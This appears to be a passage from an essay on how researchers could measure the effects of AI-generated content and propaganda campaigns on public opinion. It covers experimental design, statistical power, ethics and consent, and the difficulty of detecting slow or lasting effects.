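A comparable study of AI-written articles would need outlets willing to publish them in randomly chosen weeks. To isolate the effect of automation, the researchers could also have people write articles on the same subjects and randomise which version ran. If readers can't tell the two versions apart, they should have about the same effect. The more important question would then be how the effect changes with 300 articles instead of three, so the researchers would also have to vary the number of articles.

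A study of AI-generated content would need daily opinion surveys as well as counts of posts. King and colleagues counted individual authors partly to check that automated accounts had not produced their result, but that check is weaker now that a language model can run thousands of accounts that write like different people. The study would also need a stream of all public posts, which King and colleagues had from Twitter but researchers would now struggle to get.

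Detecting an effect half as large as the one King and colleagues found would require four times as many experiments, or 140. At two weeks each, these would take more than five years, unless the researchers studied several policy areas at once and accepted that a debate about refugees might influence one about jobs. Turnout is even less suited to repeated experiments, because researchers can't rerun an election the following week.

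The ethical obstacles are at least as serious. Harvard Magazine's *How news outlets have the power to change conversation* notes that letting researchers decide what to cover, and when, went against any reputable outlet's code of ethics. King and colleagues spent years winning the outlets' trust, and the journalists kept control of what they wrote. The articles were ordinary journalism that the outlets were happy to publish anyway, which is a defence that an experiment with covert propaganda would not have.

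Consent is the hardest part of studying spillover. Velez and colleagues could warn their participants that they might see persuasive information and tell them about it afterwards. Researchers can't do that for a whole town, and a study designed to detect spillover deliberately affects people who never agreed to take part. If it worked, it might also change the result of a real election.

Experiments that remove content are easier to defend than experiments that add it. A company that has decided to stop its chatbot citing a propaganda network could introduce the change in randomly chosen regions first, and researchers could compare opinions there with opinions elsewhere. The other regions would get the change a few weeks later. That delay would be hard to justify if the network spread false voting instructions, but easier if it published slanted articles about trade.

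### No untouched group, slow effects and changing tactics

Even these designs would miss some effects. When a story reaches the whole country, no group is untouched, so researchers can only compare one period with another. That works if the effect disappears quickly. King and colleagues found that page views of their articles fell by about 96% between the first day and the sixth, so a week was usually long enough for the effect to pass.

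The same method cannot detect lasting effects. If an article published in the first of the two weeks permanently raised opinion by 0.01 SD, opinion would still be 0.01 SD higher in the second week, and the comparison would show no difference. A decade of posts about crime might slowly change how people see their cities without producing a measurable difference between any two weeks. The study of Russian holidays has the same limitation, because one day of reduced activity in St Petersburg would not reverse beliefs Americans had already formed. Measuring slow effects would require keeping some communities free of the content for years, which a platform could do in principle but has little reason to attempt.

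Operators also choose when to post. *The Twitter Exploit* notes that the IRA's activity appears to have clustered around conventions, debates and the election, whereas King and colleagues deliberately chose quiet weeks. An article about policing may have a larger effect in the week of a police shooting, when people are looking for someone to blame, or a smaller one, because many other articles compete with it. Researchers could publish at random during such weeks, but they would need many similar shootings to average over. A real operator would also watch which posts people shared and rewrite the next ones, so the content that researchers tested in March might be very different from what voters see in October.
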